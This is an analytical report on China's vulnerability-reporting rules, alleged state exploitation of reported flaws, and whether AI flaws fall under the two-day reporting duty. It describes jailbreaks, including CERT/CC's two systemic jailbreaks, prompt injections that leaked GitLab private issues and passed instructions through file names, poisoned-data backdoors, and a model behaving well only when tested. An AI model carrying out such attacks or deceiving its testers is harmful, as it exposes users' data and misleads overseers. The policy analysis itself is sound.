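The timing makes it likely that the regulations caused the fall, but they could have done so in several ways. Cary and Del Rosso suggest in their summary that the CNVD now waits for a patch before it publishes. Later they argue that this can't be the whole explanation, because if MIIT told manufacturers about the flaws, the manufacturers would release patches and the entries would appear after a delay. The entries had not appeared, so Cary and Del Rosso conclude that at least some manufacturers never hear about the flaws. One foreign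 company told them that it filed reports with the NVDB but received none about its own products.

This argument assumes MIIT's reports reach the CNVD. If CNCERT/CC keeps them somewhere else, the entries would be missing whether or not manufacturers had patched their products. In that case, the MSS's Beijing office would not receive the reports through the CNVD either, so the missing entries could be evidence against Cary and Del Rosso's account of how the MSS gets access. Researchers may also have stopped reporting flaws to a voluntary database once a mandatory one existed.

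These explanations could all be true even if nobody used the flaws for hacking. But the fall has hurt defenders, because engineers who relied on the CNVD for warnings about their factory equipment now get hardly any from it.

### Delayed warnings before 2021

The suspicion that the MSS exploits reported flaws is older than the regulations. In *China's Ministry of State Security Likely Influences National Network Vulnerability Publications*, Moriuchi and Ladd (2017) of Recorded Future, a company that sells cyber threat intelligence, studied how quickly the CNNVD published flaws that were already public elsewhere. They compared it with the American National Vulnerability Database, using 17,940 flaws from the two years to September 2017. The CNNVD was usually faster, with an average delay of 13 days, against 33 for the American database.

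Moriuchi and Ladd then looked for exceptions, meaning flaws that the American database published within six days but the CNNVD took more than 28 days to publish. There were 268, or 1.5% of the sample. About 43% of these had a high severity rating, compared with roughly a third of all flaws. They put the probability of a difference this large arising by chance at 0.016%. They concluded that the MSS probably holds back serious flaws while it decides whether its hackers can use them.

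Their two main examples differ in strength. The CNNVD took 57 days to publish a flaw in Microsoft Office, and during that time a suspected Chinese group used it against analysts who covered telecommunications at Russian and Central Asian financial firms. But Microsoft had already released a patch, and the American database had already listed the flaw. Most of the CNNVD's readers are in China, so its delay would have done little to stop the victims from learning about the flaw.

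The other example fits the theory better. Software from the company Shanghai Adups secretly sent phone users' text messages and contact lists to a server in China. The CNNVD published this 236 days after the American database did, the longest delay in the study. Most of the affected phones were in China, where the MSS also collects intelligence, and a late warning would have kept their owners unaware.

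Moriuchi and Ladd also examined 32 flaws exploited by malware linked to Chinese groups. The American database published 31 of them first. At its usual rate, the CNNVD would have been first for about 13. But the American database published 31 of the 32 within a day of disclosure, which left the CNNVD little chance of being first. The CNNVD published 30 of them within six days, well under its own average delay.

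For comparison, the researchers checked 13 flaws exploited by the Equation Group, hackers linked to the American NSA. The American database listed 11 of these (85%) first, compared with 97% of the flaws that Chinese groups used. The samples are small, but the similarity suggests a simpler explanation, that the American database quickly lists flaws that any hackers are exploiting.

Recorded Future checked the entries again in February 2018 and found changes that are harder to explain innocently. Its *China Altered Public Vulnerability Data to Conceal MSS Influence* reports that the CNNVD had backdated 267 of the 268 slow entries by an average of 57 days. The CNNVD had also backdated 72 of 75 newer slow entries, which fell outside the original study. Recorded Future checked some ordinary entries and found no changes.

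Someone at the CNNVD must therefore have searched for the slow entries and hidden the delays. Recorded Future regards this as tacit confirmation that the MSS was evaluating flaws for its operations. That is plausible, though officials might also falsify dates to cover up slow work after public criticism. The study concerns the publication of flaws that were already known, so it does not show what the MSS did with flaws that people reported to it privately. It also predates the 2021 rules by four years, so it cannot show what happens to reports made under them.

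### Microsoft's claim about zero-days

The best-known claim about the effect of the 2021 regulations is from Microsoft's annual security report (2022). Microsoft wrote that Chinese groups had used more zero-days over the past year and that this "likely reflects" the first full year of the reporting rules. It added that the regulations "might enable elements in the Chinese government to stockpile reported vulnerabilities". The company's blog post on the report, *Nation-state cyberattacks become more brazen as authoritarian leaders ramp up aggression* (2022), was a little more cautious, stating that China's collection of zero-days "appears to have increased" after the law.

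The regulations place the duty to report on the product's own provider, so they do not require a report to the government before anyone tells the product's maker. Microsoft and the USCC's 2022 chapter both described the rules as requiring that order, and the chapter concluded that China's legislation "weaponizes" the country's security research.

Microsoft gave five examples of flaws that Chinese groups had exploited before other hackers did. The dates of these examples allow a rough check on whether the groups could have learned of the flaws from mandatory reports.

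| Product | When Chinese groups exploited the flaw | Could a mandatory report explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds Serv-U | By July 2021 | No. The regulations were not yet in force. |
| Zoho ADSelfService Plus | September 2021 | Unlikely. The flaw was public by 6 September, five days after the rules took effect. |
| Microsoft Exchange | From 21 October 2021 | Unlikely. Contestants had revealed the flaw at the Tianfu Cup a few days earlier. |
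| Zoho ServiceDesk Plus | Late October 2021 | Possibly, but Microsoft cites no report to MIIT. |
| Atlassian Confluence | Probably from late May 2022 | Possibly, but Microsoft cites no report to MIIT. |

Cimpanu (2022), in *Microsoft says Chinese APTs used the most zero-days last year*, a security newsletter, found no solid evidence that hacking units were taking flaws from the reporting system. He noted that hackers had repeatedly found serious flaws in the same products in earlier years. China also has a large security industry, so its spies can buy flaws from discreet contractors and don't need to steal reports. China's Foreign Ministry did not respond when The Record asked about Microsoft's allegations for its article *Microsoft accuses China of abusing vulnerability disclosure requirements*.

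Mandiant, a security company that now belongs to Google, counted 81 zero-days that hackers of all kinds exploited in 2021 and 55 in 2022. The drop neither confirms nor refutes Microsoft's claim, because the Chinese share could have grown while the total fell, but it shows how much the numbers vary from year to year.

Google's *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) attributes at least 10 zero-days in 2025 to Chinese espionage groups, compared with five in 2024 and 12 in 2023. These groups have used more zero-days than those of any other state for nearly a decade, so their lead began well before the regulations. The counts include only attacks that someone detected and could attribute, and a few more or fewer discoveries would change the trend.

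China has several other sources of zero-days that do not depend on companies filing reports with MIIT. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, told Cybersecurity Dive that the country has "a significant zero-day development ecosystem that includes industry, academia, and government". Charrier and colleagues describe a 2025 campaign in which Chinese hackers stole intellectual property from technology companies, possibly including source code that could help them find new flaws.

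Recorded Future interprets the drop in zero-day use since 2023 as a sign that China is saving its zero-days for a crisis, although it concedes that the numbers may reflect limited visibility. It also points to the CNNVD's growing number of member companies and to fewer public disclosures of flaws by Chinese organisations. The idea may be right, but the counts can hardly test it, because Microsoft took a rise in zero-day use as evidence that the regulations were supplying hackers, while Recorded Future takes a fall as evidence that they are adding to a stockpile.

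### Sharing among Chinese hackers

There is better evidence that Chinese hackers share flaws with each other. Analysts told DeSombre Bernsen that the government probably distributes them in tiers, with elite teams using a zero-day first and weaker teams receiving it once others have discovered the flaw. She lists contests, contractors, the CNNVD and other government databases as likely sources of the flaws. Her evidence for the tiers comes from three interviews, two with unnamed specialists and one with Cary, so it is not fully independent of his study.

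Her main example is the attacks on Microsoft Exchange email servers in early 2021. A Chinese group began exploiting a flaw on 3 January, two days before a Taiwanese researcher reported it to Microsoft. Several other Chinese groups were using the same exploit before Microsoft released a patch on 2 March, and mass attacks began the next day. Whoever supplied the exploit, the first attacks came six months before the government issued the regulations.

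The clearest known case of the state taking over a researcher's discovery also predates the regulations. As Cary recounted to The Record, MIT Technology Review reported in 2021 that the government had picked up a flaw from the Tianfu Cup, a hacking contest, within a day and used it against Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in Xinjiang. According to DeSombre Bernsen, flaws from the contest go straight to the MPS, which passes incomplete exploits to private companies to finish.

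These cases make it more believable that the state would exploit flaws from the mandatory reports, since it has exploited flaws from other sources. They also show that it had other ways to learn about flaws. None of the studies traces an attack to a report that a company filed with the NVDB. Outsiders would find such a link hard to prove, because the NVDB's reports are secret and an exploit does not show who first found the flaw.

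### The case for pooling reports

According to Cimpanu, the Chinese government responded to critics of the regulations in 2021 by saying it wanted an accurate index of vulnerabilities and wanted to stop local companies from neglecting to patch their products. Some of MIIT's work fits this purpose. A team attached to its mobile app database helps companies repair flaws, and Cary and Del Rosso expect this to improve security at weaker companies. Another 38 organisations help users of the CNVD apply its data to their own defences.

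Early reports can protect people before a patch exists. If MIIT shared the photo viewer's flaw with antivirus companies on 5 June, the companies could start blocking image files with overlong titles that day, and their customers would be safer for the 45 days until the update. In the United States, a security company typically learns of a flaw when the flaw gets a CVE number or when attackers use it against the company's customers.

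Cary and Del Rosso, among the regulations' strongest critics, acknowledge this benefit. They write that a shared pool would have "significant defensive advantages over the US ecosystem" if security companies can read all the reports, but they could not confirm that companies in China have this access. They also warn that a central store of unpatched flaws would be a valuable target for foreign spies.

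Cary and Del Rosso nevertheless advise the United States against copying the system. According to Mandiant's data for 2018 and 2019, makers patched flaws an average of nine days after receiving a report. The American government does not defend private networks, so it could do little with the information in that time. They see this as a reason to doubt China's motives.

But a short repair time limits attackers too. If a company reports a flaw on the second day and patches it on the ninth, hackers have only a week to use the report before a fix is available. They can still attack users who are slow to update, but by then the flaw is usually public and they no longer need the government's copy of the report. Early reports are therefore most useful to both sides when repairs take months, but nobody outside China knows how long repairs usually take there.

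### Microsoft restricts its early warnings

Microsoft also shares early details of flaws in its products with security companies around the world, through its Active Protections Program, so that they can protect their customers sooner. Chinese companies take part, and in 2025 some experts suspected one of them of leaking details.

In July of that year, hackers launched large-scale attacks on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software for organisations. Microsoft blamed Chinese groups for at least some of the attacks, and Beijing denied involvement. According to Satter's Reuters report, *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system*, Microsoft had notified members of the programme about the flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, and saw the first attempts to exploit them on 7 July. Some experts thought the most likely explanation was that a member had misused the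 information. Microsoft declined to discuss its investigation, so this remains an allegation.

Microsoft changed the programme anyway. A spokesperson, David Cuddy, said the new limits applied to members in "countries where they're required to report vulnerabilities to their governments", according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). Those members now get a general written description instead of proof-of-concept code, according to Paganini's *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (2025).

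Microsoft thus restricted companies because of the law in their country, without publicly showing that any of them had leaked. The 2021 regulations probably would not have required a leak. A Chinese antivirus company does not supply SharePoint, so Article 7 would not normally oblige it to report a SharePoint flaw to MIIT. However, a company that belongs to the CNNVD has a quota of flaws to submit to the MSS, and early details from Microsoft would make that quota easier to fill. Microsoft's contract forbids companies that receive these details from taking part in attacks, but Microsoft would struggle to detect a private submission.

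Whatever caused the attacks, the restriction disadvantages Chinese users of Microsoft's products, because their security companies must now build protections from a written description, without code to test them against.

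## Whether a jailbreak counts as a security vulnerability

The two-day reporting duty applies to a jailbreak only if the AI system is a "network product" and the jailbreak is a "security vulnerability". Neither point is clear. The 2021 regulations took effect more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, and a lawyer applying them to a chatbot has to rely on a few general words in the regulations, along with the Cybersecurity Law and the national standards.

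### Is an AI model a network product?

The regulations apply to hardware and software products. Neither Duan and Xie nor Garrigues reports a fuller definition, and the Cybersecurity Law does not contain one. In CSET's translation of the amended law, Article 76 defines a network as a system of computers or other devices that collects, stores, transmits, exchanges and processes information. It also defines "cybersecurity" and "network operator", but not "network product" or "vulnerability".

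Whether a model counts as software depends largely on how it reaches its users. If a company sells a photo editor with a model inside it, the editor is software and the model is one of its components. An open-weight model is harder to place, because it is a file of numbers that does nothing until another program loads it. Even NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, a post by the company's security staff, describes models both as "software artifacts" and as "parameterized mathematical systems". But developers usually release the weights with code for running them, and the whole package looks like software.

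A hosted chatbot, which runs on the company's own servers, fits the term "network product" least well because most people would call it a service. The Cybersecurity Law covers providers of "network products and services", as did the 2019 draft of the regulations in DigiChina's translation. The reporting duty in the final regulations refers only to products, which suggests that the drafters left services out on purpose. If so, the company is only a network operator with respect to its chatbot, and Article 8 requires it to repair flaws but not to report them.

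MIIT could answer that the company also distributes a phone app, which is certainly software, and that the app and the model behind it make up one product. This is plausible because much modern software runs partly on its maker's servers. But the ministry dropped its draft's wording on services from the final regulations, which suggests that it didn't intend to cover them.

A company that escapes the regulations in this way still has a general duty to report under the Cybersecurity Law, with no fixed deadline. That duty, now in Article 24, covers "security defects, vulnerabilities, or other risks" in services as well as products.

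### What the national standards count as a vulnerability

Two national standards on vulnerabilities took effect on 1 June 2021, three months before the regulations. Both are recommended standards and, unlike the regulations, are not binding, but an official deciding what "vulnerability" means would probably consult them.

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Vulnerability Identification and Description Specification* (2020) defines a vulnerability as a "defect or weak point" that arises, intentionally or not, while someone designs, builds, configures, tests, operates or maintains a network product or service, and that "may be exploited". The missing check in the photo viewer easily fits this definition, and on a literal reading a jailbreak does too. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a weapon, but explains it when the user phrases the request differently,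 has a weak point that the user can exploit. The definition does not require the weak point to be in code, or the exploit to damage a computer.

The CVE catalogue uses a narrower definition, which Microsoft's *Definition of a Security Vulnerability* quotes from the rules of MITRE, the American organisation that maintains the catalogue. Under those rules, a vulnerability is "a weakness in the computational logic" of software or hardware that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability when someone exploits it. An attacker can use it to read something secret, change something without permission or stop the system from working. Someone who gets a chatbot to give them a recipe for an illegal drug has usually done none of these things.

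American usage varies, however. The glossary entry *vulnerability* from NIST, the US standards institute, includes a definition about as broad as the Chinese one. That definition covers weaknesses in a system's procedures and internal controls that a threat source could exploit or trigger.

The second Chinese standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Guidelines for categorization and classification of cybersecurity vulnerability* (2020), seems to fit jailbreaks less well. It sorts vulnerabilities into code problems, configuration errors, environmental problems and "others". The closest match for a jailbreak is the input validation error, a type of code problem in which a program fails to check its input properly. But the examples are technical. In command injection, for instance, the program fails to filter out special elements and so builds a command that its maker never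 intended. A jailbreak can consist of ordinary sentences, with no special elements to filter out. It could still go under "others", which covers any vulnerability that fits nowhere else.

The standard's severity scale is a bigger problem. Its four levels depend on how serious the consequences are for "the target object" and how easily an attacker can cause them. The target of a jailbreak is the chatbot, which keeps working normally, while the people in danger are those the user might harm with the answer. An official who followed the scale literally could give the lowest rating to a jailbreak that produced instructions for a biological weapon. This suggests that the drafters were thinking about harm to computer systems, although a low rating would not stop a jailbreak from counting as a vulnerability.

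The Cybersecurity Law can support either reading. Its definition of cybersecurity includes preventing the "illegal use" of networks, and someone who gets a chatbot to write phishing emails is arguably using a network illegally. But the definition is also about keeping networks stable and reliable and protecting their data. Article 24 lists vulnerabilities alongside "other risks", so "vulnerability" cannot cover every risk, and a provider could accept that a jailbreak is a risk but deny that it is a vulnerability.

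China has a separate standard for chatbots and similar services, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), in force since 1 November 2025. It covers training data, model security and security measures, and has an annex on the main risks in training data and generated content. A provider could argue that the government deals with harmful answers through this standard. But the standard's Chinese title begins with "cybersecurity technology" (网络安全技术), so the government evidently regards the safety of these services as part of cybersecurity.

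Chinese specialists haven't settled on a vocabulary. The security company Qihoo 360 titled a report on large models *大模型安全漏洞报告*, using the same word for vulnerability (漏洞) as the regulations, and its section on the model layer covers data poisoning, backdoors and adversarial attacks. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究*, write about risks (风险) instead. They complain that existing classifications are fragmented and propose dividing the risks into those inside the model and those in its application. MIIT has had a vulnerability database for AI products, CAIVD, since December 2025, but the database's existence does not oblige anyone to report to it.

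### Six kinds of AI flaw

The table applies both tests to six kinds of flaw. The results follow from the wording of the rules and standards, and MIIT could decide differently.

| Flaw | Is it in a network product? | Is it a security vulnerability? | Two-day duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A code bug in software that serves models | Yes | Yes | Covered |
| A prompt injection that makes an agent leak data | Yes, if customers install the agent | Yes | Covered, but arguable for a hosted agent |
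| A jailbreak of a hosted chatbot | Doubtful | Doubtful | Arguable |
| A jailbreak of an open-weight model | Probably | Doubtful | Arguable |
| A backdoor planted through training data | Probably, if users download the model | Probably | Arguable, but close to covered |
| A dangerous ability or deceptive behaviour found in testing | Depends on how the model reaches users | Probably not | Outside |

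Serving software, which loads a model, passes it users' requests and returns its answers, can have ordinary code bugs. For example, some model file formats can contain program code, which an insecure loader will run. An attacker can then publish a doctored model file and take over the computers that load it. A company that supplies the loader in China must report this flaw within two days. So must a company that has built the loader into its own product, as Alibaba Cloud probably had to do with the flaw in Log4j. A company that only runs the loader on its own servers is an operator and does not have to report the flaw.

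An agent is an AI system that can take actions, such as opening files or sending emails. A prompt injection can make an agent leak its user's private data. The flaw fits the broad category of input validation errors, and the harm is a traditional one because someone reads data that should be secret.

GitLab, a platform where programmers store code and track their work, had a similar flaw. An attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, a note that only certain people are supposed to see. The record in GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page in an online vulnerability database, lists the affected versions and the updates that fix them. GitLab reserved a CVE number on 4 April 2024, so it knew of the flaw by then, and the record became public on 13 February 2025. Under the 2021 regulations, a provider in GitLab's position would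 have had to report the flaw to MIIT roughly ten months before the public found out.

A jailbreak of a hosted chatbot may not meet either test, because the chatbot may be a service instead of a product, and the jailbreak may be an "other risk" instead of a vulnerability. MIIT would have to establish both that the chatbot is a product and that the jailbreak is a vulnerability to show that the provider broke the two-day rule, so a provider that does not report has a respectable legal defence. But as Alibaba Cloud's suspension showed, a legal defence may offer little protection in practice.

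An open-weight model meets the product test more easily, since people download it and run it themselves. But a jailbreak of such a model is harder to call a vulnerability, because it gives people who hold the weights little they couldn't get by retraining the model until it no longer refuses.

By contrast, a company that builds a product on the model, such as a customer-service assistant, needs the model's refusals to withstand customers' attempts to bypass them. If it supplies the assistant as software, it is also a provider with its own duties. If jailbreaks counted as vulnerabilities, every such provider would have to report a jailbreak within two days of learning that it worked on its product. MIIT could receive hundreds of reports about a single jailbreak of a popular model, whether or not anyone had a fix.

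An attacker could plant a backdoor in an image classifier by adding doctored pictures to its training data, so that it mislabels anything with a certain small mark but otherwise works normally. This is the model-level flaw that most resembles an ordinary vulnerability, because the attacker creates a specific defect and can exploit it with a specific trigger. The Chinese definition expressly includes intentional defects. It does not list training among the stages at which a vulnerability can arise, but the omission probably doesn't matter, because training is how a developer builds a model.

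Article 7 requires a provider to notify the supplier of a flawed component, but a set of images probably doesn't count as a hardware or software component. The developer might therefore have to report the backdoor to MIIT without having to warn whoever supplied the poisoned data.

**A dangerous ability or deceptive behaviour.** A model that can guide a beginner through making a dangerous pathogen has no defect in the usual sense, since the danger comes from something it does well. It is certainly a defect if a model behaves well only when it can tell that it is being tested, but the Chinese definition also requires that the defect "may be exploited", and a model that misleads its own developer can do harm without any attacker. The flaw would meet this requirement if outsiders could trigger the behaviour with a particular input, because it would work much like a backdoor.

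Such findings might still be "other risks" under Article 24 of the law, which has no two-day limit. Article 20, which lawmakers added in 2025, commits the state to strengthening "risk monitoring and assessment" for AI but does not require companies to report anything. The 2021 regulations therefore probably cover a model with a planted backdoor but not one that learned to deceive its testers by itself.

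### The dispute over CVE numbers for models

Security specialists outside China disagree about whether a flaw in a model should get a CVE number. NVIDIA's security staff argue that it almost never should. They say most proposals for such numbers describe one of three things: a bug in the surrounding software, tampering with the model or its data before it reached the user, or a statistical behaviour that is normal for models, such as memorising training data. In their view, only the bug should get a number, and it should be assigned to the framework or application that contains the bug.

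They propose two questions for any suspected flaw in a model. The first is whether the model has failed at its intended task in a way that breaks a security guarantee. The second is whether the problem is specific enough to this model that a number would help its users find and fix it. They answer no to both in almost all cases. They make an exception for deliberately planted backdoors, because the poisoned weights are a particular file that users can identify.

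They support the first answer by comparing a model to a database behind a badly written website. An attacker who sends cleverly worded queries through the site can extract secrets one bit at a time. The database works as designed, so the flaw is in the website. Likewise, they argue, a model that answers a malicious prompt is only applying its parameters as trained, and the application should have caught the prompt.

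The comparison with a database works well for some attacks, such as copying a model by sending it huge numbers of queries, but less well for jailbreaks. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and a jailbreak makes that training fail, whereas nobody expects a database to judge whether a query is malicious. Software can also behave exactly as its programmer wrote it and still have a vulnerability, as the photo viewer with its missing check does, so saying that a model behaved as trained does little to show that a jailbreak isn't one.

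NVIDIA's second question is harder to answer. A CVE record is useful because people can look up which versions to replace. If a jailbreak works on every model, and a slight variation of it works after each fix, users can't use a version number to confirm that they are safe.

Even if NVIDIA is right, its argument mainly settles whether the flaw belongs to the model or to the application around it. Its staff accept that a CVE number for an attack on a model could be assigned to the application. The distinction matters when one company trains a model and another builds a product on it. With a hosted chatbot, the same company usually does both, so it would have to report the flaw under the Chinese rules in either case, provided that the chatbot counted as a product and the flaw as a vulnerability.

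The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), the American coordinator, treated jailbreaks as a matter for the vulnerability system. In April 2025 it published vulnerability note VU#667211, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*. One jailbreak used a fictional scenario and affected eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. The other began by asking the chatbot how it should not reply, and affected seven. Each worked across services with almost identical wording.

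CERT/CC rated the jailbreaks as low in severity on their own, but considered them more dangerous because so many services shared the weakness. NVIDIA's staff would treat that as a reason not to count the jailbreaks as vulnerabilities, since a problem that affects every model fails their second question. The note lists no CVE number. It shows that a major coordinator will pass jailbreak reports to vendors and warn the public, but not that jailbreaks meet the CVE definition.

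Prompt injection is better established in vulnerability catalogues. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a companion list of types of weakness rather than individual flaws, has an entry for it, CWE-1427. The entry covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to tell users' input from the developer's instructions. The flaws that GCVE lists under CWE-1427 include GitLab's, several in Salesforce's programming tools, and one in the code editor Windsurf that let an attacker put instructions in a file name.

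This is only limited evidence against NVIDIA's position, because the CWE entry attributes the weakness to how the product builds its prompts, and the CVE records name applications. Windsurf's record mentions SWE-1, the model the editor was using, but lists the editor as the affected product. NVIDIA's staff would also assign the CVE number to the editor. The CWE entry does show that an attack written in ordinary language can count as exploiting a security vulnerability, which matters to the argument that the Chinese categories are too technical to include such attacks.

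### DeepSeek's answer to CERT/CC

CERT/CC told DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, about the jailbreaks on 6 March 2025, 50 days before it published the note. DeepSeek's reply, dated 27 March, is the only company statement on the page, although CERT/CC wrote in the note that various vendors had provided statements and changed their services. CERT/CC recorded that it had received nothing from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or X.

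The example sent to DeepSeek apparently showed its chatbot revealing "internal parameters" and its system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer gives a model. DeepSeek concluded that the model had made these up and that no real information had leaked. It therefore considered the matter "a traditional jailbreak attack" and not "an architectural-level vulnerability". It did not deny that the jailbreak could get around the model's restrictions, and it promised to keep improving the model's protections. The page marks DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by the first jailbreak, but the note's text lists it among the services that both jailbreaks affect.

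DeepSeek's reasoning depends on whether anything secret leaked. That is close to the CVE definition, but the Chinese national standard requires no leak. The standard also covers weak points that arise in configuration or everyday operation, not only those in a product's architecture. DeepSeek's wording leaves open whether a jailbreak might be some lesser kind of vulnerability. The company was writing a short reply to an American organisation, and it may classify jailbreaks differently when it deals with MIIT.

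If a Chinese provider does not classify jailbreaks as vulnerabilities, Article 7 does not apply to them and the provider has no duty to report them within two days. MIIT would then receive no report under that article to pass on to CNCERT/CC and the police. If the jailbreak did count as a vulnerability in one of DeepSeek's products, the report would have been due around 8 March, 19 days before the company answered CERT/CC. Providers have only two days to decide whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability, a question on which specialists disagree.

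The provider first decides by itself whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability, and outsiders cannot check that decision because reports to the NVDB are secret. The provider has good reasons to choose the narrow definition, since reporting every jailbreak would be a lot of work and would draw MIIT's attention to the provider's failures. If MIIT later disagrees, the provider will usually get only an order and a warning.

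The narrow definition would also free researchers from the limits on publishing and on telling people abroad, because those limits apply only to vulnerabilities in network products. But a researcher can't safely rely on the provider's view, because the police or MIIT might take the broader one. The ordinary maximum fine for breaking the publication rules is now twice that for a provider that fails to report. As long as the definition stays unclear, a cautious researcher has to assume that a jailbreak is a vulnerability and not publish it, even though a cautious company can decide that it isn't one and not report it to the government.

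## How China collects reports of AI flaws today

Two parts of the Chinese state have opened databases for flaws in AI products since December 2025. MIIT oversees one, CAIVD. The other belongs to the CNNVD, which a bureau of the MSS runs. Both expand existing channels for software flaws to cover AI, although it is still unclear whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability.

### MIIT's database for AI products

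The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, launched CAIVD on 12 December 2025 under the guidance of the ministry's Cybersecurity Management Bureau, which also runs the NVDB. According to the launch announcement, carried by the financial news service 智通財經 (2025), CAICT is to collect and verify vulnerabilities in AI products and urge providers to fix them promptly. The announcement sets no deadlines or penalties.

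The announcement describes a system of one main database and five specialised ones, which cover general network products, industrial control systems, government products, mobile apps and connected vehicles. Cary and Del Rosso found the same five specialised databases in 2023, so CAIVD appears to be an addition to them, though its exact place in the system is unclear from the announcement.

MIIT has grouped AI products with factory controllers and phone apps by placing CAIVD in this system. This suggests that the ministry regards at least some AI products as network products, though the 2021 regulations leave open whether they are. An official who wanted to apply the two-day duty to a chatbot could cite this grouping. The chatbot's provider could reply that launching a database doesn't widen a regulation's scope, and that the announcement mentions AI products but not services.

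The announcement also does not specify who may submit reports. If CAIVD follows the 2021 regulations, providers would report flaws in their own products and other finders could report voluntarily. In 2023 the NVDB's platform accepted reports only from Chinese nationals with a Chinese telephone number. The same restriction at CAIVD would exclude foreign researchers who find flaws in Chinese models, even though many people outside China use these models.

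The announcement also does not list the kinds of flaw that CAIVD accepts. It refers only to "security vulnerabilities", which leaves unclear whether jailbreaks count.

A month after the launch, CAICT published *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance. CAICT warns in the preface that AI risks take more varied forms and are harder to test for than those of traditional network security, and that traditional management mechanisms do not fit them well. The warning is general and does not refer to CAIVD, but CAICT had just added AI to a system designed for ordinary software.

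At a press conference on 26 August 2026, Xin Guobin, a vice-minister at MIIT, included the database in the ministry's plans for 2026 to 2030. He promised to build it well and use it well (建好用好), to monitor AI security risks and to share information about them (卢 and 代, 2026, *工信部：建好用好人工智能产品安全漏洞库*). He listed research on "value alignment", which aims to make AI systems act on human values, as a separate task. This is a small hint that MIIT does not expect the database to deal with a model that deceives its testers.

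### A second database under the CNNVD

The CNNVD started its own National AI Security Vulnerability Database (AIVD) in April 2026. The similarly named CAIVD belongs to a different part of the government.

| | CAIVD | AIVD |
|---|---|---|
| Started | 12 December 2025 | April 2026 |
| Run by | CAICT, under MIIT's guidance | The CNNVD, which an MSS bureau runs |
| Announced purpose | Collect and verify flaws, and urge providers to fix them | Find and pool flaws, and coordinate the response |
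| Known contributors | None named at the launch | Security companies chosen as technical support units |

The organisers of a security conference in Chongqing announced AIVD's first technical support units on 22 September. According to Chongqing Daily's *如何应对人工智能安全漏洞 院士专家来渝论道* (2026), more than 1,600 people attended, and one parallel session covered research on AI vulnerabilities and how to govern them. Wu Shizhong, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, spoke about open scientific questions in testing the safety of large language models.

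The security firm Venustech, one of the chosen companies, described the work in *启明星辰入选国家人工智能安全漏洞库首批技术支撑单位* (2026). It submits, verifies and analyses flaws, regularly assesses AI vulnerabilities and helps respond to emergencies. The company attributes its selection to outstanding results in this work during 2026, so it was evidently contributing before it was selected.

This is much like the CNNVD's network of support companies, which must submit a set number of flaws each year. Venustech does not mention a quota for AI flaws, but if AIVD also rewards companies for what they submit, it could collect many flaws without any legal duty to report. Cary and Del Rosso think the MSS evaluates flaws submitted to the CNNVD for use in hacking, and their reasons apply to AIVD too, since the same organisation runs both. However, their study predates AIVD, and there is no public evidence of how the MSS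 uses AI flaws.

The CNNVD also wants to influence how other organisations handle AI flaws. In July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, it led the founding of an alliance for governing AI vulnerabilities. Venustech, a founding member, writes in *启明星辰成为首批人工智能安全漏洞治理联盟成员单位* (2026) that the alliance aims to standardise how people discover, report, handle, disclose and share AI flaws. Members will help draft the standards. Advice on when a researcher may publish a jailbreak could therefore come from a group led by the CNNVD, which an intelligence service runs. Such advice would not be binding by itself, but an official interpreting the vague wording of the 2021 regulations might well consult it.

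### The 2025 test of Chinese models

In 2025, before either database existed, a public test of Chinese AI models revealed 281 flaws, of which 177 were specific to large models. The other 104 were presumably the kinds of flaw that occur in any software, such as a web page that shows one user's data to another.

The organisers thus counted weaknesses found only in large models alongside ordinary software flaws. This makes it harder to argue that the Chinese term for "vulnerability" covers only mistakes in conventional code. But the flaws "specific to large models" could be prompt injections that leak a user's files rather than jailbreaks, since prompt injection also depends on how a language model treats text.

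The totals do not show how serious the 177 flaws were, how many were jailbreaks or whether the developers fixed them. They are also weak evidence of how secure Chinese models are compared with others, because the number of flaws found depends on how many people looked, how long they spent and what they counted as a separate flaw. For example, one tester might count all the reworded versions of a jailbreak as a single flaw, while another might report each version separately.

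### Public warnings about AI products in 2026

State databases have also warned the public about particular AI products. On 2 April 2026, the CNNVD published a bulletin on a surge in AI-related vulnerabilities found over ten days in late March. Trivium China's *China’s vulnerability database flags surge in AI security flaws* (2026) links the bulletin to the government's continuing concern about security flaws in OpenClaw, an AI agent.

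The surge may have come from more people looking for flaws, or from the CNNVD starting to count more of them as AI-related, rather than from AI products becoming less secure in late March. The CNNVD started AIVD the same month it published the bulletin.

#### The warning about Claude Code

On 8 July 2026 the NVDB warned that its monitoring had found a "security backdoor" that posed a serious danger in Claude Code, a programming agent made by the American company Anthropic. According to 证券时报's *工信部发布关于防范AI编程工具Claude Code安全后门隐患的风险提示*, the NVDB said that a built-in mechanism sent users' locations, identity markers and other sensitive information to a remote server without their consent. It told users to uninstall versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 or upgrade to a version without the code. It also advised organisations to control which outside servers their programming tools could contact.

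The hidden code did exist, and a developer known as Thereallo had found it by taking Claude Code apart, according to *偷藏3个月，Anthropic删除识别“中国AI”的隐藏代码* (屠, 2026). When a user sent Claude Code's traffic through an intermediary server, the program checked whether the user's computer was set to a Chinese time zone. It also compared the server's address with a list of 147 entries, including the domains of Chinese AI companies and of services that pass on requests to Claude, according to *Anthropic 回应 Claude Code 暗藏代码检测中国用户* (杨, 2026).

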